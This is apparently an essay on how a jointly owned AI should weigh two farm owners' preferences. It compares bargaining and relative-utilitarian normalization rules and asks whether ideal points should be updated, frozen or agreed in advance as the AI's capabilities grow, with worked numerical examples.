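On the farm, a game like this would remove one source of error. Ana could no longer gain by telling the AI that her favourite plan is worth 1.5, because the scale would depend on what she would give up for a chance at that plan. The players have to know each other's utilities, although the arbitrator doesn't. That is plausible for two people who have farmed together for years, but much less plausible for a hundred strangers.

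The game also assumes that a player who wins the right to choose can find their best outcome. Ana would have to ask the AI to find hers using the same flawed model. In the thousand-policy example with standard normal errors, her best policy is worth 3.24 above average, but the one the AI finds is worth 2.29. If she knows this, she will compare every offer with 2.29, so the game will in effect use an ideal point that is too low. The owner with the noisier model would gain less from winning, and relative utilitarianism would give that owner extra weight.

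If the AI played the game for the owners, it would check each claim against the same model that produced it. A plan that the model overrates for Ana would pass the test, and she would learn of the mistake only after the field was under water.

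## Should ideal points change when the AI can do more?

Even if both preference models are perfect and every search finds the best policy, Ana's and Ben's ideal points can change, because the AI may learn to do things it couldn't do when the owners first set their scales. A longer search or a model error can also raise the top score, but neither changes the AI's real options. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the length of the tasks AI models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. These are mostly software tasks, and their length is measured by how long they take a skilled human. A scale based on an early version of the AI can therefore go out of date quickly, but replacing it changes who gets what.

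### A thousand times as much to divide

This example uses new numbers for Ana and Ben. The AI can provide $R$ units of machine work, of which Ana gets $r$ and Ben gets $s$, with $r+s=R$. Ana always has a use for more, so her utility is $r$. Ben soon has most of what he wants, so his utility is $s/(s+1)$. His first unit is worth 0.5, and his utility stays below 1 however much he gets. Both lower anchors are 0. Each owner's ideal point is their utility from getting all $R$ units, which is $R$ for Ana and $R/(R+1)$ for Ben.

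Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both owners the same fraction of their ideal point:

$$\frac{R-s}{R}=\frac{s/(s+1)}{R/(R+1)}.$$

Multiplying out gives $s^2+2s=R$, so $s=\sqrt{R+1}-1$. Relative utilitarianism instead maximizes

$$\frac{R-s}{R}+\frac{R+1}{R}\cdot\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

The slope of this sum is zero when $(s+1)^2=R+1$, which gives the same answer. The two rules agree because the frontier is symmetric once both scales run from 0 to 1. Nash's rule, which uses no ideal points, also gives this split.

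With one unit to divide, Ben gets 0.414. If the AI improves until it can provide 1,000 units and the owners update their ideal points, he gets 30.6.

Now suppose they keep the ideal points from when $R$ was 1, which are 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Kalai-Smorodinsky then requires $r=2s/(s+1)$. Substituting $r=1{,}000-s$ gives $s^2-997s-1{,}000=0$, so Ben gets 998. Relative utilitarianism maximizes $r+2s/(s+1)$, which gives $(s+1)^2=2$ however large $R$ is, so Ben gets 0.414 again and Ana gets the entire increase in $R$.

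| | Ana's units | Ben's units | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R=1$, both rules | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| $R=1{,}000$, updated, both rules | 969.4 | 30.6 | 0.968 |
| $R=1{,}000$, frozen, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.0 | 998.0 | 0.999 |
| $R=1{,}000$, frozen, relative utilitarianism | 999.6 | 0.414 | 0.293 |

The frozen Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both owners the same multiple of their old best outcome. Ben's utility can never reach twice his old best, so Ana can never get as much as 2 units, even if the AI could provide a billion. Freezing matters even when the AI can provide only 2 units. Ben then gets 1 under the frozen Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and 0.414 under frozen relative utilitarianism, compared with 0.73 if the owners update their ideal points.

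Ben might dislike the result of updating, which cuts his share from 41% to 3%, or to 0.1% with a million units. A reader raised a similar worry in a comment on Armstrong's *Synthesising divergent preferences*, which combines conflicting preferences using a min-max scale. The reader feared that because a slight preference against wiping out beetles is so easy to satisfy, the AI might keep a few beetles in a box and use nearly everything else for other purposes.

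But Ben is much better off than before, with his utility up from 0.293 to 0.968. Restoring his 41% share would take another 384 units from Ana and raise his utility to 0.998. Ben can reasonably complain about his falling share only if he has a claim to the resources themselves, regardless of what he would do with them.

### Why other options might matter

Updating ideal points lets a new plan change the ranking of two old ones, which violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* in its loose form. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) separates two conditions that Arrow's argument combines. Independence in the narrower sense requires that the ranking of the available options not depend on what people think of unavailable ones. *Menu independence* requires that removing an option not change the ranking of those that remain.

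Sen's impossibility result implies that no rule can satisfy both menu independence and the narrower independence condition along with Arrow's other requirements, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of the two at a time. Weakening menu independence leads to relative utilitarianism with each person's scale running from the worst to the best *available* option. Weakening the narrower condition also leads to relative utilitarianism, but with scales that run from the worst to the best *possible* option, whether or not it is available now. When an AI becomes able to do more, the first result supports updating the ideal points, and the second supports basing them on a fixed reference set. Both theorems require at least eight possible options when there are two people.

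They argue for looking beyond the menu with an example from David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option $x$, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option $y$, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only $y$ would cure. If $x$ and $y$ are the only options on the scale, each child's favourite counts as 1 and the other option as 0, so $x$ wins by 4 to 1. Adding hypothetical options in which one of the other four children dies shows how little one extra toy matters to them. If 1,000 toys then count as 0.999 for each of the four, $y$ wins by nearly 5 to 4.

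Sen gives a reason to consider what is available. Someone may politely leave the last apple in a basket but happily take one when there are two, because taking one no longer means taking the last. A fairness rule could likewise treat giving someone half a farm as generous when the AI can do little more for anyone, and as stingy when it can do far more.

Dhillon and Mertens open by quoting an argument for letting a rule depend to some extent on other options. If comparisons between people must be based on their preferences, the only way to tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another is to see how they rank both against further options. A rule that ignores all further options loses this information. For example, Ana's choice of meadow over wheat doesn't by itself show whether she cares a little or a lot.

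This argument doesn't show that the further options have to be feasible. Ana can compare the meadow with a wetland that the AI can't yet build, and her answer is as informative before the AI learns to build it as afterwards. Peitler and Schlag read Dhillon and Mertens as assuming menu independence, so Dhillon and Mertens's theorem supports using the fixed set. In bargaining, however, Peitler and Schlag apply the menu-based version, which Peitler describes as scaling over the options that are better for everyone than disagreement.

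Many new abilities leave both kinds of scale unchanged. Peitler and Schlag call an option *comparable* to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, possibly a different lottery for each person. Adding or removing comparable options doesn't affect their menu-based rule. If the AI learns a new way of mowing that neither owner values above their current best plan or below their current worst, the owners may want to use it, but they have no reason to change their scales. The question of changing them arises only when a plan falls outside someone's current range.

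In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) measure how a planner trades one person's chance of getting their favourite outcome instead of their least favourite against another person's. Under relative utilitarianism the exchange rate is always one for one, even when someone's range changes. With $R=1$, a 1% chance of one unit for Ana counts as much as a 1% chance of one unit for Ben. With $R=1{,}000$ and updated scales, the same is true of a 1% chance of 1,000 units. That prize is 1,000 times as good as one unit for Ana but only twice as good for Ben, so each point of Ben's raw utility now counts as much as 1,001 points of Ana's, instead of 2. Börgers and Choo present their theorem as a description of a planner's choices, not as an argument that planners should choose this way.

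### Who can lose when the AI improves

A new ability only adds options, but updating the ideal points to reflect it can leave one of the owners worse off. Suppose the same plan is best for both owners and worth 1 to each. The AI then learns to turn the whole farm into a wetland, which is worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben. If lotteries are allowed, Kalai-Smorodinsky now selects a one-in-three chance of the wetland, which gives Ana 1.33 and Ben 0.67. Each gets two-thirds of their best attainable outcome, but Ben gets a third less than before.

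*Individual monotonicity*, the distinctive axiom of Kalai-Smorodinsky, protects a person only while the *other* person's best attainable utility stays the same. Ana's has doubled, so the axiom doesn't protect him. Nash's rule and relative utilitarianism would both keep the original plan here.

Relative utilitarianism can do the opposite and hurt the person who gains the new option. Suppose the plans have these values, with both lower anchors at 0:

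| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All meadow | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | **1.025** |
| Half and half | 7 | 6 | **1.30** | 0.85 |
| All wheat | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Greenhouses | 0 | 40 | not available | 1.00 |

Before the AI can build greenhouses, the owners choose half and half. Once it can, Ben's ideal point rises from 10 to 40, so his utility from every other plan counts for a quarter as much as before, and the farm becomes a meadow. His utility falls from 6 to 1 because the AI can now build greenhouses, even though it doesn't build them. Kalai-Smorodinsky would give him about a 49% chance of the greenhouses and an expected utility of 20. The two rules shift the outcome in opposite directions, as they do when an ideal point is overstated, but here the higher ideal point is correct.

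The owners will notice this. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Ana benefits if the AI studies wetlands that only she would enjoy. Under relative utilitarianism, Ben might prefer that the AI not learn about greenhouses.

One way to prevent losses is to make the existing compromise the new lower anchor each time the AI improves. But then the result depends on how often the owners renegotiate. Suppose Ben already has $s$ units of machine work when $D$ more become available, and the owners consider only divisions that leave neither of them worse off. Measuring both ideal points over those divisions, Kalai-Smorodinsky, relative utilitarianism and Nash's rule all give Ben a new total $s'$ with

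$$(s'+1)^2=(s+1)^2+(s+1)D.$$

If Ana and Ben agree on a split at $R=1$ and renegotiate once at $R=1{,}000$, Ben ends up with 36.6 units instead of the 30.6 he would get if they started from scratch. If they renegotiate after each of ten doublings, from 1 unit to 1,024, he ends up with 347, or 34% of the total. If they renegotiate after every tiny increase, he ends up with nearly half, because the most either of them could get from each increase is all of it, so they split it about equally however much they already have.

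In 1977, Ehud Kalai proposed the *step-by-step* property, which requires that negotiating in stages, with each agreement as the starting point for the next, lead to the same result as negotiating everything at once. He showed that, under some further conditions, only *proportional* rules have this property. These rules keep people's utility gains in a fixed ratio, such as two points for Ana for every point for Ben. Nobody loses under such a rule when the AI gains an ability.

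A fixed ratio requires some way to compare Ana's points with Ben's. Normalization was supposed to provide one, and frozen ideal points can. With ideal points of 1 and 0.5, the frozen Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the two-to-one proportional rule. It satisfies the step-by-step property, but it also gives Ben 998 units out of 1,000. Anyone who wants the property has to either accept results like that when one person's utility levels off or find a better source for the ratio.

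### Best for an agent with what powers?

A commenter on *Synthesising divergent preferences* asked whether the top of Armstrong's min-max scale was the best policy an unlimited agent could follow or the best one a human could realistically follow. Armstrong first answered that either would work for normalization.

The commenter replied that they lead to very different scales. With unlimited power, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible could convert the entire universe to that purpose. If a human would get one 8-billionth of the universe, the gap between the best and worst outcomes would be 8 billion times larger for the unlimited agent. For a utility function with strongly diminishing returns, the gap might be only 2 or 100 times larger. If the two preferences had equal weight on the human scale, the second would therefore have between 80 million and 4 billion times the weight of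 the first on the unlimited scale. Ana's utility for machine work resembles the first preference, and Ben's resembles the second.

Armstrong conceded that his answer was wrong and said the scale should use the best and worst the person could do themselves. The commenter had already asked whether "realistic" meant for that person, for a typical human or for the most capable human alive. Each choice gives different weights. Using the person's own abilities seemed especially strange, because an AI would then derive different values from two people who were identical except that one was more capable.

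Armstrong replied, much as in his willingness-to-pay argument, that min-max should count every consequence of a person's switch from opposing a utility function to maximizing it. If the person is about to program an AI, those consequences are enormous and belong in the calculation. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding what to do with their own powers. For a jointly owned AI, it suggests measuring both owners against what the AI can do, which removes the difference between a capable owner and a less capable one. But it makes their relative weights depend on which version of the AI they own, even though an upgrade doesn't change what Ana and Ben want, so the commenter's complaint applies here too.

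Armstrong acknowledged that his method is inconsistent over time, so he would apply it only once, at a particular moment. The commenter objected that people would almost certainly regret this, which suggested to him that something is wrong with the method. Armstrong answered that any scale based on differences in expected future value has the same problem. In his example, a utility function $u$ can go to 0 or 1 within the next day but can change by at most $10^{-10}$ after that, while another, $v$, becomes 1 only if the person performs the same action every day for ten years. If the person normalized in two days instead of today, the tiny differences that remain in $u$ would take up its entire scale, so $u$ would have far more weight against $v$.

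He considered choosing an idealized past moment, somewhat like a veil of ignorance, but thought this only meant picking a different time. He also argued that "regret" has an unusual meaning here, because people would still hold the same preferences and regret only how those preferences were weighted against each other.

Armstrong's example is a good argument against renormalizing whenever the situation changes. Once the first day is over, only unimportant decisions still depend on $u$, and a new scale would inflate their importance. But the example doesn't show that all dates for setting the scale are equally good. The table above shows what happens if Ana and Ben set their scales just before a thousandfold improvement and never change them.

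The commenter would rather keep options open than commit to any scale, and would accept this one only as a second-best if time or competition forced a choice. Armstrong was less inclined to wait because he denied that people have true values that further thought would uncover. He thought that different assumptions about a person lead to different values, and that people can choose among them only by relying on their own contradictory preferences about preferences. Someone who expects philosophical progress has more to gain from postponing most of the decision. But the AI may be able to do much more by then, so the owners would still have to decide which of its abilities count.

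### Freezing or choosing a reference

Freezing the scales makes the AI's decisions predictable. Under relative utilitarianism, the weights stay the same, so adding a third plan never reverses the ranking of two others. Neither owner can gain by steering the AI's research toward plans that merely stretch or protect a scale. However, the date of the freeze permanently affects the AI's decisions, even though the owners may have chosen it only because they bought the AI then.

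A fixed reference capability makes the scale independent of that date. The owners could set the reference to what a skilled farm manager could achieve, what the AI could do with 100 units of machine work, or, as in Peitler and Schlag's second theorem, everything that might ever be possible. If they set it at $R_0$ units, relative utilitarianism gives Ben $\sqrt{R_0+1}-1$ units, as long as that many are available. Kalai-Smorodinsky requires $r=(R_0+1)\,s/(s+1)$. The table shows what Ben gets when the AI can actually provide 1,000 units.

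| Reference | Ben under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Ben under relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 998 | 0.41 |
| 100 units | 899 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 units | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.001 | 999 |

The rules agree only when the reference matches what the AI can do. In the last row, relative utilitarianism's result is more defensible than it looks. If a million units might one day be possible, then 1,000 matter little to Ana but are nearly everything Ben could want. This is a reason to favour Ben, as in the kindergarten example, because he has more at stake. No similar argument supports the Kalai-Smorodinsky result, which leaves Ben with almost nothing because Ana can't yet have more than a thousandth of her reference outcome.

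A fixed reference therefore fits relative utilitarianism much better than Kalai-Smorodinsky. Someone still has to choose the reference, and each owner can work out which one suits them. Using "everything possible" would require the AI to estimate how much Ana would value outcomes that nobody can yet produce or simulate well. It also isn't neutral, because a vast reference helps whoever's utility levels off soonest.

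Updating the ideal points avoids both the arbitrary date and the remote possibilities. It also gives the most moderate results in the machine-work example. However, it can make people worse off when the AI improves, and protecting them with a new lower anchor makes the outcome depend on the number of renegotiations. At the least, the owners need to set the schedule before they know whom it will help.

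### Agreeing before the AI improves

They can also agree in advance on what to do at each level of capability. A complete policy already covers cases where the AI has become more capable. An ideal point over such policies averages over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and doesn't have to change when one of them happens.

Suppose the owners believe the AI is equally likely to stay at 1 unit or reach 1,000. Ana's ideal point is then $(1+1{,}000)/2=500.5$ and Ben's is $(0.5+0.999)/2=0.7495$. Relative utilitarianism gives each point of Ben's utility $500.5/0.7495\approx668$ times the weight of one of Ana's, whichever case occurs. If the AI reaches 1,000 units, the best split satisfies $(s+1)^2=668$, so Ben gets 24.8 units. If it stays at 1 unit, Ben gets the whole unit.

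| Agreement | Ben's units if $R=1$ | Ben's units if $R=1{,}000$ | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update afterwards | 0.414 | 30.6 | 485.0 | 0.631 |
| Agree in advance | 1 | 24.8 | 487.6 | 0.731 |

Both owners expect to do better by agreeing in advance. Ana gives up 0.586 units if the AI stays weak, and Ben gives up 5.8 if it becomes strong. Each gives up something that matters little to them for something that matters more. Applying the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to the same advance plans gives almost the same result, with Ben getting 24.5 units if the AI becomes strong. Owners who update afterwards miss this trade because each new scale reflects only the case that occurred.

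Peitler describes Baris's 2018 derivation of relative utilitarianism, which builds in this kind of planning. An arbitrator who doesn't know which options will be available chooses a result for each possible set of options, and the average of those results must solve the average problem. The rule then applies to the whole plan, and later improvements don't change that plan.

The advance agreement has to hold even when the outcome is bad for one of the owners. If the AI stays at 1 unit, Ana gets nothing and has a strong reason to ask to renegotiate. The owners could build the agreement into the AI's instructions, but they would have to do so before either knows what the AI will be able to do, and ensure that neither could change the agreement alone.

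They also need to agree on the probabilities. If Ana expects rapid progress and Ben expects little, they can't compute a common average. Peitler and Schlag cite Philippe Mongin's 1990s proof that when people disagree about both probabilities and values, a group can't in general respect every unanimous preference and also act on one coherent set of probabilities and utilities. The owners could use an outside forecast. They could also agree on a formula for each capability level without weighting the levels, but then they would give up trades like the one in the table.

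If the owners can commit and roughly agree on a forecast, agreeing in advance seems better than the alternatives. It takes the AI's growing abilities into account without giving either owner a new scale to argue over after each upgrade. The agreement still needs a fallback for abilities the owners didn't foresee. Reasonable fallbacks are updating the ideal points on a fixed schedule for Kalai-Smorodinsky and using a broad fixed reference for relative utilitarianism, provided the owners choose the fallback before anyone knows whether the next discovery will be a wetland or a greenhouse.
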